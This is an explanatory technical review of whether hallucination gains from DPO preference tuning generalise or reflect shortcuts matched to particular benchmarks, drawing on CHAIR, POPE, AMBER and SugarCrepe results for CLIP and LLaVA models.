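# Do hallucination gains from preference tuning depend on how the rejected answers were built?

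## Preference pairs, hallucination benchmarks and the competing explanations

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which a language model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. It makes the chosen answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected answer. Developers often use it to reduce hallucination, which is content that the image, the supplied text or the known facts do not support. For example, a model may mention a dog that is not in the photograph it is describing, or invent a prize when writing a biography.

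There are several ways to produce the rejected answers in preference pairs. The choice matters because hallucination benchmarks also need false content, which their designers either write into the questions or prompt the model to produce. If the training pairs and the benchmark get their false content in similar ways, a model may improve on the benchmark without becoming more accurate elsewhere.

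### How a pair trains the model

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) includes two systems' captions for a photograph of a woman on the phone. One is "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", and the other is "A woman is talking on a cell phone". The photograph has no bench in it, so if the prompt is "Describe this image", the second caption can serve as the chosen answer and the first as the rejected one.

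The usual way to train on such pairs is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the older first step of fitting a separate reward model and minimise this loss directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

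- $x$ is the prompt, together with the image if there is one. $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one ("winner" and "loser").
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the weights that training adjusts.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before tuning.
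- $\beta$ is a positive constant that controls how closely the tuned model stays to the reference model. A larger value keeps it closer.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

The quantity $\Delta(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely an answer has become since tuning began. The expression inside $\sigma$ is therefore a margin, the change for the chosen answer minus the change for the rejected one, scaled by $\beta$. Before tuning, the margin is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. A margin of 2 lowers the loss to 0.13, and a margin of −2 raises it to 2.13. So the loss falls when the model makes the caption without the bench more likely, or the caption with the bench less likely. It also falls when both become less likely, provided the rejected caption drops further. *Mitigating Hallucination Through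 Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to the loss to stop the chosen answer from becoming less likely. Rafailov and colleagues show from the gradient that each update gives the most weight to pairs the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

The formula has no term for accuracy. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its words, so the words that the two answers share at the beginning cancel out, and everything after the first difference can affect the loss. The bench caption is wrong, but it is also four words longer than the other answer, names one more object and has a second clause. A model that learned to avoid any of these three features would lower its loss on this pair without looking at the photograph.

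*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) divides the difference between two answers into the behaviour that people really prefer, a shallow bias that accompanies it in the data (for instance, chosen answers might use certain words more often), and random variation in wording. The random variation mostly slows learning. The shallow bias is worse, because a model can fit it and look well trained. From here on, "shortcut" means a shallow feature of this kind, which a model can use to tell chosen from rejected answers without checking their accuracy.

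### Where the rejected answers come from

How much room a pair leaves for shortcuts depends on the construction method, the procedure that produced the rejected answer.

The most direct way to build preference pairs is to sample several answers and rank them. For *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) sampled answers from their own image-and-text model and asked crowdworkers which one hallucinated less, with helpfulness as the tie-breaker. They collected 10,000 such preferences for about $3,000 and used them to train a reward model rather than using DPO. Models can also do the ranking. In the VLFeedback dataset, twelve models wrote the answers and GPT-4V graded them, according to a comparison of published preference data in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024). Ranked answers contain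 mistakes that models really make, but two freely sampled answers also differ in length, order, detail and tone, and any of these can correlate with the ranking.

Yu and colleagues had people correct the model's answer instead. Annotators rewrote only the wrong segments, so the original became the rejected answer and the edited version the chosen one. The answers averaged 64 words, with 2.65 corrected segments each. Objects accounted for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20%, numbers for 16.5% and attributes such as colour for 10%. They then gave the corrected segments extra weight in the loss. They argue that the method excludes both shallow bias and random variation, which is probably too strong. It does remove most differences of order and style, but the corrected segments in the chosen answers were written by people and the segments they replaced by a model, so the two sets of answers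 still differ systematically in who wrote those segments.

The opposite procedure starts from a good answer and inserts errors. The POVID dataset uses 17,000 existing training answers as the chosen answers, and GPT-4V adds mistakes to them to create the rejected ones. According to Amirloo and colleagues, the instructions to GPT-4V specify the kinds of mistake, such as wrong attributes and incorrect relationships in captions, or faulty reasoning that builds on a hallucination. This method is cheap and lets researchers control the type of error. But the errors are GPT-4V's imitations of hallucinations, and the model being trained might never have made them.

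Liu and colleagues combine sampling with rewriting. One model writes a detailed caption of the image, and a language model compares answers sampled from the model in training with that caption, labeling each claim as consistent or inconsistent. Any mistake in the caption carries over into these labels. A language model then writes the chosen answer from the consistent claims and the rejected answer from the inconsistent ones. The false claims therefore come from the model in training, but the final wording of both answers comes from the rewriter.

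Other methods make the model hallucinate by obscuring the image. In POVID's second stage, the model predicts each next word of the chosen answer while seeing only a noisy version of the image, so it relies on which words usually follow in text. Amirloo and colleagues found that this word-by-word procedure can corrupt one part of a noun phrase and leave the rest, which produces nonsense. They worried that the model already assigns such phrases a low probability and learns little from them. Broken phrasing also creates an obvious shortcut, because the model can use it to distinguish the rejected answer without using the image. In their own version, they mask the model's attention to parts of the image, keep the rejected answer close to the chosen one, and use a sentence-similarity model to check that the two differ in meaning, not just style.

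Finally, a hallucination metric can rank the answers. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025) sample two answers, run an object detector over the image, and choose the answer with the smaller share of its mentioned objects missed by the detector. Discarding ties removes nearly 90% of the data and leaves about 70,000 pairs for one of their two models. Their scoring formula is the CHAIR metric, which several benchmarks also use to grade the tuned model.

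### What the benchmarks test

CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced, applies to free descriptions of an image. In the form that Compagnoni and colleagues use, it has a per-object and a per-caption version:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with at least one hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

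The caption with the bench mentions a person, a phone and a bench, so its per-object score is 1/3, and it counts as one hallucinated caption. Lower is better on both scores. Rohrbach and colleagues found the objects by matching words against the 80 categories of COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, with a synonym list that maps, for example, "player" to "person". An invented object outside the 80 categories does not count toward either score. The scores also depend on the prompt. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) changed the request from "a short caption" to "a brief description", and the model LLaVA's per-object score rose from 10.5% to 18.8% and its captions grew longer.

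Two common benchmarks apply CHAIR to COCO photographs. CHAIR-MSCOCO uses 500 images and finds objects by word matching. Object HalBench uses 300 images and has GPT-3.5 extract the objects from each description. Yu and colleagues added eight differently worded prompts to make its results more stable. Papers that use Object HalBench often call the per-caption rate "response-level" and the per-object rate "mention-level".

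*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has a generative part and a yes/no part, both on 1,004 images chosen to avoid common training data. In the generative part, the prompt is "Describe this image." *AMBER* reports per-object CHAIR, the share of answers with any hallucination (Hal), and the share of mentioned objects that annotators had listed in advance as absent but tempting (Cog). It also reports coverage (Cover), the share of annotated objects that the answer mentions, because a model can avoid false objects by naming few objects. *AMBER* averages the per-object score across images, whereas Object HalBench pools all mentions first, and the two results can differ a good deal. If one answer has 1 false object out of 2 and another has 1 out of 10, the average is 30% but the pooled rate is 17%.

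POPE, from Li and colleagues, tests models with yes-or-no questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" instead of having them describe the image. The standard version has 500 COCO images and six questions for each, three with the answer "yes" and three with the answer "no". In its three variants, the absent objects for the "no" questions are chosen at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from those that most often appear alongside what is in the picture. *RePOPE* (2025), a re-examination of the benchmark's labels, points out that the "yes" questions are identical in all three variants.

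The main POPE score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects it confirms). A model that always says "yes" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 66.7. MultiModal-GPT, one of the models Li and colleagues tested, scored almost exactly that. They therefore also report the share of "yes" answers. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) distinguishes four ways to get a yes or no out of a model, and could not verify which one any of the published baselines it surveyed had used.

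AMBER's yes/no part resembles POPE but adds questions about attributes, numbers, actions and whether two objects touch. Its F1 treats "no" as the answer to detect, which reverses the effect that a bias toward "yes" or "no" has on POPE's F1. The early model mPLUG-Owl, which said "yes" to 96% of the random POPE questions, had an F1 of 68 there but only 17 on AMBER's object-existence questions. Tuning that only made a model say "no" more often could therefore raise its AMBER F1 substantially. Wang and colleagues compute accuracy over all questions to guard against this.

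MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, has 96 open-ended questions of eight types, including counting, spatial relations and questions about absent objects. Sun and colleagues kept questions on which an early LLaVA model hallucinated. GPT-4 rates each answer without seeing the image, using a list of the image's contents and a human-written reference answer. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination. Yu and colleagues found the image annotations too incomplete to detect hallucinations reliably, and used human judges instead. With only 96 questions, one changed verdict also moves the hallucination rate by about one percentage point.

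For text models the counterpart of CHAIR is FActScore. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, prompt a model with "Tell me a bio of" and a person's name, split the biography into atomic facts (short statements with one piece of information each), and check every fact against Wikipedia. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the same two steps. The score for an answer $y$ with the set of facts $A_y$ is

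$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of facts in } A_y \text{ that Wikipedia supports}}{|A_y|}$$

and the model's score is the average over the prompts it does not decline. ChatGPT, in the 2023 human evaluation, produced about 35 facts per biography and scored 58%. Like CHAIR, FActScore measures precision and ignores recall, so a model can raise it by declining difficult names or by leaving out uncertain details.

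*TruthfulQA* (2021) instead tests for imitative falsehoods, which are popular misconceptions that a model picks up from human writing. Each item is a short general question that invites a familiar but false answer. Evaluators either judge the model's written answer or, in the multiple-choice form, compare the probabilities it gives to true and false options. The questions need no specialist knowledge, and *TruthfulQA* warns that a high score does not imply truthfulness in a specialised field.

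### Three explanations and their predictions

A model that improves on one of these tests after preference tuning may simply have become more accurate. On this account, it has learned to check what it says against the image or what it knows, so it should improve on every test of accuracy, whether the task is to describe an image, answer yes-or-no questions or write a biography. The gains may differ in size because some tests leave less room to improve, but they should not depend on how the rejected answers were built.

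Skills may carry over between formats, because descriptions and yes/no answers seem to draw on much the same perception. Li and colleagues compared two models' POPE answers with the captions the same models wrote. Of 1,303 objects for which InstructBLIP had answered "no", none appeared in its captions. For MiniGPT-4, 5 of 1,445 did. However, these models had not been tuned to reduce hallucination, and two abilities that agree in an untuned model can diverge when training targets one of them.

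The competing explanation is that the gain comes from a match between the preference pairs and the benchmark. A benchmark is matched if it shares at least one of the following with the method used to build the pairs: the task format, the type of error, the generator of the false text or the scoring rule. For example, Compagnoni and colleagues' pairs share CHAIR-MSCOCO's descriptive format, error type, formula, category names and synonym list. They share little with POPE beyond a focus on objects, and almost nothing with FActScore. If the match is responsible, gains should be smaller on benchmarks that resemble the pairs less.

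Reported gains differ widely between benchmarks. Liu and colleagues' method did less well than plain DPO on Object HalBench, and they suspect a mismatch between their pairs and that benchmark. But plain DPO was trained on the same data, so a mismatch in the data cannot be the whole reason. Ordinary supervised training provides better evidence that format alone can produce a gain. When Sun and colleagues added yes/no questions to the training data of a LLaVA model, its POPE score rose from 76 to 82, while its score on MMBench, a multiple-choice test, rose only from 39 to 43. Multiple-choice training data raised the MMBench score by almost 10 points and the POPE score by 4. They attribute this pattern to the answer format that each type of training data shares with its benchmark. When the yes/no questions were the only addition, the model's score for open conversation on LLaVA-Bench fell from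 81 to 30.

A match may mean that the model has learned a real but narrow skill, such as checking whether an object is present, even if it still miscounts or misplaces objects. That is enough for someone who needs a model that does not invent objects. Or the model may have learned a shortcut, such as relying on a turn of phrase that GPT-4V often uses when it inserts mistakes, which is useless when the false content comes from another source.

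A rebuilt benchmark can distinguish between the two explanations. It tests the same errors as the matched benchmark, but its false content was produced by a different method. If GPT-4V wrote the false captions in training, the rebuilt benchmark might use invented objects that people added, or errors from another model's own samples. A model keeps its gains on the rebuilt benchmark if it learned to check for objects, but not if it learned the shortcut.

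| Explanation | Matched benchmark | Rebuilt benchmark, same errors | Benchmarks with other errors and formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| General improvement | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Narrow skill | Gain | Gain | Little or no gain |
| Shortcut | Gain | Little or no gain | Little or no gain |

All three rows predict a gain on the matched benchmark, so a gain there doesn't distinguish between them. Each row describes a pure case, but one tuning run can teach a bit of each. It is then more useful to measure how much of the gain remains in each column further to the right.

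The rebuilt test works only if the new method removes the shortcut. If GPT-4V's false captions are longer than the true ones, and the human-written replacements are too, a model that prefers short captions will pass both tests and appear to have the skill being tested. POPE's three variants are a partial rebuild. They change how the absent objects are chosen but keep the question template and the source of the labels, so they can expose a model that rejects only unlikely objects, but not one that has learned to answer "no" to the template. Tests such as CHAIR are harder to rebuild because the model being tested writes the false content. An experimenter can change the prompt, the images, the list of objects or the program that finds them, but has to argue each time that the test still measures the same error.

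## Measuring whether gains concentrate on matching benchmarks

If gains come from a match between training pairs and benchmarks, a model trained on one kind of rejected answer should improve most on the benchmarks that resemble those answers. Testing one tuned model isn't enough to show this, because some benchmarks are easier to improve on than others. It takes several models, each trained on rejected answers built in a different way, and all scored on the same benchmarks.

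### Recording the overlap

The first step is to record which of five properties each training set shares with each benchmark. Four of them can make a benchmark matched: task format, error type, generator of the false content and scoring rule. The fifth is the source of the images or topics, such as COCO photographs or people with Wikipedia pages.

The last property differs from the other four because a model can get better at COCO photographs by training on more of them, even if it learns nothing from the rejected answers. When the images overlap, the comparison therefore needs a baseline model trained on the same images without the rejected answers.

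It is best to fill in this record before looking at any scores, because otherwise an analyst can nearly always find some property that the most improved benchmark shares with the pairs and call that benchmark matched. After filling in the record, the analyst picks one property to study and counts a benchmark as matched if it shares that property with the pairs. Ideally, the matched and unmatched benchmarks don't differ in the other four properties.

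### Computing the matched excess

Let $s_{ij}$ be the score on benchmark $j$ of a model trained on set $i$, and let $b_j$ be the baseline model's score on the same benchmark. The gain is

$$g_{ij} = s_{ij} - b_j$$

with the sign flipped for measures such as CHAIR, where lower is better. The matched excess is the average gain on matched benchmarks minus the average gain on unmatched ones:

$$E = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(i,j)\in M} g_{ij} \;-\; \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{(i,j)\in U} g_{ij}$$

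$M$ contains the combinations of training set and benchmark that match on the chosen property, $U$ contains the rest, and $|M|$ and $|U|$ are their sizes. The benchmarks must use comparable units, since averaging a change in accuracy with a change in a judge's rating would be meaningless.

If the excess is near zero, training helped about as much on unmatched benchmarks as on matched ones. A large excess means the gains are concentrated on benchmarks that match the training pairs. Either a narrow skill or a shortcut can produce a large excess, so we can't identify the cause from the excess alone.

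### CLIP trained on three kinds of false caption

In *SUGARCREPE*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with the right structure for this calculation. They used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and captions into vectors and scores how well they match by how similar their vectors are. Ordinary fine-tuning pulls each photograph's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. In their variant, called NegCLIP after an earlier model, the batch also contains hard negatives, which are false captions that differ only slightly from the true ones.

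This experiment used contrastive training on a matching model, which differs from preference tuning in several ways. CLIP doesn't generate text, so the experiment can't measure how often a tuned model would hallucinate. Rules produced the false captions, whereas preference pairs often contain the model's own mistakes. The training also had no reference model to limit how far the tuned model could change. But Hsieh and colleagues tested every training set on every kind of test, which a paper proposing a single construction method can't do.

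They made the false captions with the program behind CREPE, an earlier benchmark. It has three rules:

- REPLACE changes one word or phrase, so that bears fighting "in the water" fight "in the soda".
- SWAP exchanges two, as in "A fence standing behind a woman looking at an elephant".
- NEGATE inserts "no" or "not", as in "A red fire not hydrant on a city sidewalk".

Each test shows the model a COCO photograph with one true and one false caption, and the model passes if it gives the true one the higher similarity. Chance is 50%. Hsieh and colleagues then built SugarCrepe, a new benchmark with better-written false captions. For the model trained on REPLACE captions, the overlap record looks like this:

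| Property | Older REPLACE test | Older SWAP and NEGATE tests | SugarCrepe's REPLACE test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task format | Same | Same | Same |
| Error type | Same | Different | Same |
| Generator of the false captions | Same | Same program, different rule | ChatGPT, with filtering |
| Scoring rule | Same | Same | Same |
| Source of the images | COCO | COCO | COCO |

Comparing the three older tests therefore shows mainly the effect of matching the error type, while comparing an older test with its SugarCrepe version shows mainly the effect of the generator. These are the gains on the older tests, in percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning:

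| False captions in training | REPLACE test | SWAP test | NEGATE test |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLACE | **17.5** | 21.2 | 23.9 |
| SWAP | 5.8 | **25.7** | 16.4 |
| NEGATE | 0.2 | 0.1 | **38.4** |
| *Baseline score (%)* | 77.1 | 68.8 | 61.2 |

The matched gains, in bold, average 27.2 points. The six unmatched gains average 11.3, so the matched excess is 15.9 points.

In each column, the matched training set produced the largest gain. On the REPLACE test, REPLACE training gained 17.5 points, SWAP training 5.8 and NEGATE training 0.2. The top row looks like a counterexample because the REPLACE-trained model gained less on its own test than on the other two, but comparing within a column is safer because it holds the test fixed.

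With only three training sets and three tests, there are six ways to pair them, so the true pairing would have the highest total by chance one time in six. Hsieh and colleagues also trained another image network, RN50, from scratch with the same three kinds of false caption. Its matched gains average 31.8 points and its unmatched gains 4.0, an excess of 27.8. The pattern is the same but stronger, though both grids use the same tests and the same rules for false captions.

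### Why the baseline cancels in a balanced table

Measured against the original CLIP instead of the ordinarily fine-tuned one, the average matched gain still exceeds the average unmatched gain by 15.9 points. Both averages fall, to 21.5 points for matched benchmarks and 5.6 for unmatched ones. The NEGATE gain falls from 38.4 points to 22.7, because the rest only recovers what CLIP lost when ordinary fine-tuning cut its score from 76.9% to 61.2%.

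It stays the same because the table is full and balanced. Each test appears once among the three matched results and twice among the six unmatched ones, so it makes up a third of each average. Both averages therefore subtract the same amount, the mean baseline score $\bar b$:

$$E = \Big(\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{j} s_{jj} - \bar b\Big) - \Big(\tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{i\neq j} s_{ij} - \bar b\Big) = 96.2 - 80.3 = 15.9$$

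The same argument works for any number of training sets, as long as each benchmark has the same weight in both averages.

With only one training set, the baseline does not cancel out. If Hsieh and colleagues had trained only the REPLACE model, its matched gain minus its average unmatched gain would be −5.1 points against ordinary fine-tuning and +5.5 against the original CLIP. The choice of baseline would determine whether the gains seemed larger on the matched test or the unmatched ones. A hallucination paper that introduces one construction method and reports five benchmarks has the same problem.

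Even in a balanced table, the measured size of the gains depends on the baseline. Ordinary fine-tuning is the better baseline for measuring them because it separates the effect of the false captions from the effect of more training on COCO.

### Ceilings and units

The REPLACE-trained model's odd row is partly a ceiling effect. The baseline already scored 77% on the REPLACE test, which left at most 23 points to gain, against 39 on the NEGATE test. One remedy is to measure the share of the baseline's errors that training removed:

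$$r_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij} - b_j}{100 - b_j}$$

By this measure, the REPLACE-trained model removed 76% of the errors on the REPLACE test, 68% on SWAP and 62% on NEGATE, so its largest gain is now on the matched test. Across the whole table, matched training removed an average of 86% of errors and unmatched training 33%, a difference of 53 percentage points.

If we use the share of errors removed instead, the baseline no longer cancels, and the excess becomes 64 with the original CLIP as the baseline. This measure is also unstable when the baseline makes few errors, since going from 98% to 99% counts as removing half of them. It also assumes that a perfect score is possible. People scored 95.3% on the older REPLACE test, so the REPLACE-trained model, at 94.5%, had almost nothing left to gain. On the NEGATE test, the NEGATE-trained model scored 99.5%, slightly above people at 99.3%, which is a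 reason to suspect that it had learned a shortcut.

It makes sense to report both measures, and a human score where one exists. Percentage points are easier to compare across baselines, but they understate concentration when the matched scores are close to the ceiling, as they are here.

### How models without the image passed the older tests

Hsieh and colleagues found that models can often pick the right caption without seeing the photograph. They tested Vera, which rates how plausible a statement is, and a second model that rates grammar. Each chose the caption it scored higher. On nine of ten tasks from CREPE and two similar benchmarks, ARO and VL-CheckList, at least one of these text-only models beat all 17 versions of CLIP. On CREPE's SWAP task, Vera scored 70.8% and the best CLIP model scored 32.7%. When ARO shuffled the words of COCO captions, the grammar model picked the original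 74.3% of the time, compared with 44.9% for the best CLIP model.

The blind models could do this because people wrote the true captions, while mechanical rules produced the false ones. Some of the false captions, such as "The grass is eating the horse", are implausible enough to reject without seeing the photograph.

These cues probably explain some of the unmatched gains too. The REPLACE-trained model gained 25 points over ordinary fine-tuning on a test with shuffled captions, although its training had replaced words and never moved them. A model that had learned to detect damaged sentences would show this kind of gain. If so, the 11.3-point average for unmatched tests partly measures that skill rather than general improvement, because all three older tests share a generator that damages sentences.

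SugarCrepe's construction removes the two cues in three stages. ChatGPT first writes the false captions, with instructions to keep them logical and fluent. The researchers then compare each one with its photograph and discard any that turn out to be true. The last stage, adversarial refinement, works as follows:

1. For each example, compute two gaps, the true caption's plausibility score minus the false caption's, and the same for grammar.
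2. Place the example on a 100 × 100 grid according to its two gaps, each of which can range from −1 to 1.
3. Pair each cell with its mirror image through the centre, where both gaps have the opposite sign.
4. Drop examples at random from the fuller cell of each pair until the two cells hold equal numbers.

Suppose the true caption is more plausible by 0.3 and more grammatical by 0.1 in 50 examples, and the false caption is more plausible and more grammatical by the same amounts in 20 others. The procedure keeps all 20 and a random 20 of the 50. Each of the two models then picks the true caption about half the time across the whole benchmark. Both scored between 49% and 50% on every part of SugarCrepe.

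The finished benchmark has 7,512 examples, divided into REPLACE, SWAP and ADD (which adds an object or attribute). Hsieh and colleagues left out NEGATE because the words "no" and "not" would always show which caption was false.

### What remained on the rebuilt benchmark

SugarCrepe is a rebuilt benchmark for two of the three training sets, REPLACE and SWAP.

| Training and test | Gain on older test | Gain on SugarCrepe | Errors removed, older test | Errors removed, SugarCrepe |
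|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPLACE | 17.5 points | 3.5 points | 76% | 23% |
| SWAP | 25.7 points | 5.4 points | 82% | 18% |

About a fifth of each gain remained on the new tests. A ceiling effect can't explain the drop, because the share of errors removed fell by a similar amount. The new tests weren't harder overall either, since the baseline scored 85% and 71% on them, compared with 77% and 69% on the older versions. With all three training sets included, the matched excess for these two error types drops from 14.7 points to 3.3.

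Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to exploit artifacts of the false captions. The results support this for most of the gain, but the models may also have learned a small real skill. The remaining gain of 5.4 points is not a very precise estimate, because it comes from one training run and amounts to a net 49 more correct choices among SugarCrepe's 912 SWAP examples.

Ordinary fine-tuning raised CLIP's SugarCrepe scores more than the false captions did. It added 4.0 points on REPLACE, 7.6 on SWAP and 10.5 on ADD. Comparing the matched models only with the original CLIP would have shown gains of 7.5 and 12.9 points, but more than half of each would have come from training on COCO captions. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) warns that SugarCrepe also takes its images and captions from COCO.

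### Objections to SugarCrepe as a clean test

Refinement only removes cues that its two text models can detect. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) tested other text models on SugarCrepe. The grammar model used for filtering averaged 52.7%, but two related models averaged 68%, and the language model Flan-T5-XL reached 79.5%. A captioning model that they fine-tuned on COCO and tested without images averaged 82.4%, while CLIP, which was given the images, averaged 72.9%. The captioning model was nearly perfect on ADD, where false captions tend to be longer, but on replaced objects it scored 72% to CLIP's 91%.

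So the gains that remained on SugarCrepe may partly come from a shortcut, such as recognising the style of a COCO caption. The earlier result still holds, because the gains fell sharply when two cues disappeared and would presumably fall at least as much if the others disappeared too. A large loss on a rebuilt benchmark is informative even if the rebuild leaves some cues in place.

Models can also improve on SugarCrepe without hard negatives. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports a 7.67-point gain for SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, but cautions that training data can imitate SugarCrepe's caption patterns to some extent.

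Two later benchmarks change the images as well. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, built one from computer-generated scenes of simple objects. Each item has two images and two captions, and a model must match them in both directions, which random scores would achieve one time in six. CLIP's SugarCrepe average rose from 73.0% to 81.0% with ordinary COCO fine-tuning, and the original NegCLIP scored 83.6%. On the synthetic scenes, CLIP scored 1.4% both before and after fine-tuning, and NegCLIP scored 1.8%.

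Scores this close to zero could hide a modest improvement, but the test can detect some gains. Miranda and colleagues trained a small network on COCO, without hard negatives, to align words with image regions. It raised CLIP's score to 15.1%, which is still just below chance.

Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, used realistic synthetic images in which an edit changes only 8% of the pixels on average. NegCLIP scored 7.0% on their two-way matching test. They conclude that training on false captions does not transfer to edited images, but they compare NegCLIP with a different CLIP model, which scored 7.8%. The CLIP model that NegCLIP started from scored 4.4%, so NegCLIP improved slightly, though some of the gain may again come from COCO.

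### Correct captions that the trained models reject

Another weakness of all the tests with one true and one false caption is that a model can pass by rejecting anything that looks altered, because the false caption is always an altered version of the true one. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) checks for this by adding a correct rewording of each true caption. For the true caption "brown grass" and the false caption "blue grass", the rewording might be "chestnut grass". The model passes only if both correct captions score higher than the false one. The models tested include versions of CLIP trained on CREPE's REPLACE and SWAP captions, as in Hsieh and colleagues' experiment, and models from other methods that also train on false captions.

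| Model | Replaced words, one true and one false caption (%) | Same, with a correct rewording added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 |
| Trained on CREPE's REPLACE captions | 73.7 | 53.9 |
| SVLC | 76.6 | 44.5 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| *Chance* | 50.0 | 33.3 |

DAC-LLM's lead over CLIP shrinks from 26 points to 2, and SVLC's disappears. The REPLACE-trained model keeps 7 of its 12 points, and the SWAP-trained model keeps 7 of its 10 on swapped words. Training on false captions therefore seems to have taught these last two models something about meaning, along with a tendency to reject altered text.

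Kamath and colleagues attribute the tendency to the training data. Every altered caption in it is false, so a model can lower the loss just by detecting the alteration. It can do the same with preference pairs whose rejected answers are good answers with errors inserted.

Their remedy was to add correct rewordings to the training set. Compared with training on false captions alone, this raised the score on replaced words from 55.7% to 58.0%. It also reduced the cases in which the model ranked one correct caption above the false one and the other below it, from 21.0% to 16.9%. But the benefit was specific to the kind of change used in training. A model trained only on swaps, true and false, scored 61.9% on swaps and 51.6% on replacements, while a model trained only on replacements scored 55.6% and 59.0%. Averaged over the two tests, the model trained on the matching kind of change scored about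 7 points higher than the other model.

*SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) adds a second correct caption to SugarCrepe's examples. Models trained on hard negatives have mixed results on the new benchmark, SugarCrepe++. The original NegCLIP still beats CLIP on four of the five kinds of change, including by 10 points on swapped objects and 13 on swapped attributes. When the change replaces a relation, such as "beside the water" with "far from the water", NegCLIP leads CLIP by 4 points on SugarCrepe but trails it by 4 on SugarCrepe++. In Delisle and Perona's tests, the newer CLoVe, which also trains on hard negatives, beat CLIP by 6 points on SugarCrepe but lost to it by 9 on SugarCrepe++.

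### Negation

The largest matched gain, 38.4 points for NEGATE, has no counterpart in SugarCrepe. It is also the most likely to come from a shortcut, since a model could pass the NEGATE test by treating "no" and "not" as signs of a false caption. The NEGATE-trained model gained almost nothing on the other older tests and 0.3 points on ADD, SugarCrepe's closest test.

*Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write more fluent negations, such as a woman walking on the beach "without her dog". The original NegCLIP does better than CLIP on CREPE's clumsy negations, but it lost that advantage when the test was rebuilt with fluent ones, scoring 62.7% to CLIP's 66.4%. The rebuilt test still had the keyword problem, because the negated caption was always the false one.

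Singh and colleagues also trained a model, CoN-CLIP, on such captions. Its score on SugarCrepe rose by 4.4 points, so the training helped on a test without negations. In *Know "No" Better*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) then tested CoN-CLIP on descriptions with true negations. Each description contains a negation that fits one of two image regions, and the model has to choose that region. CoN-CLIP scored 55.5% and the original CLIP 57.7%. Park and colleagues trained a model on captions with accurate negations instead, and it scored 64.1%.

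Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, found a similar result with four-option questions in which the correct answer can be either a negated or an affirmative sentence. Neither NegCLIP nor CoN-CLIP improved on the original CLIP.

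## Comparing gains across benchmarks in image-and-text models

Studies of generative image-and-text models rarely include a full grid like the one Hsieh and colleagues built for CLIP. But many papers test earlier methods alongside their own on the same base model, usually LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model from 2023. Comparing these methods gives something close to a grid, although they also differ in their images, training settings and number of preference pairs.

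### Question-answering pairs and descriptions

*Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compares its method, HDPO, with several earlier ones. Lower is better in the first two columns of scores, and higher is better in the last two.

| Method | Source of the rejected answers | Hallucinated captions, CHAIR (%) | Hallucinated descriptions, AMBER (%) | Yes/no F1, AMBER | F1, POPE |
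|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Untuned model* | | 51.2 | 35.1 | 74.5 | 86.1 |
| SeVa | Model's answers to noisy images | 54.6 | 35.6 | 84.1 | 86.8 |
| CSR | Model's own low-scoring answers | 19.6 | 16.9 | 76.0 | 87.0 |
| HA-DPO | Model's descriptions before correction | 37.2 | 29.9 | 78.2 | 86.9 |
| BPO | Noisy images and inserted errors | 42.2 | 33.5 | 84.5 | 83.1 |
| HDPO | Three methods, described below | 16.6 | 15.8 | 84.1 | 86.8 |

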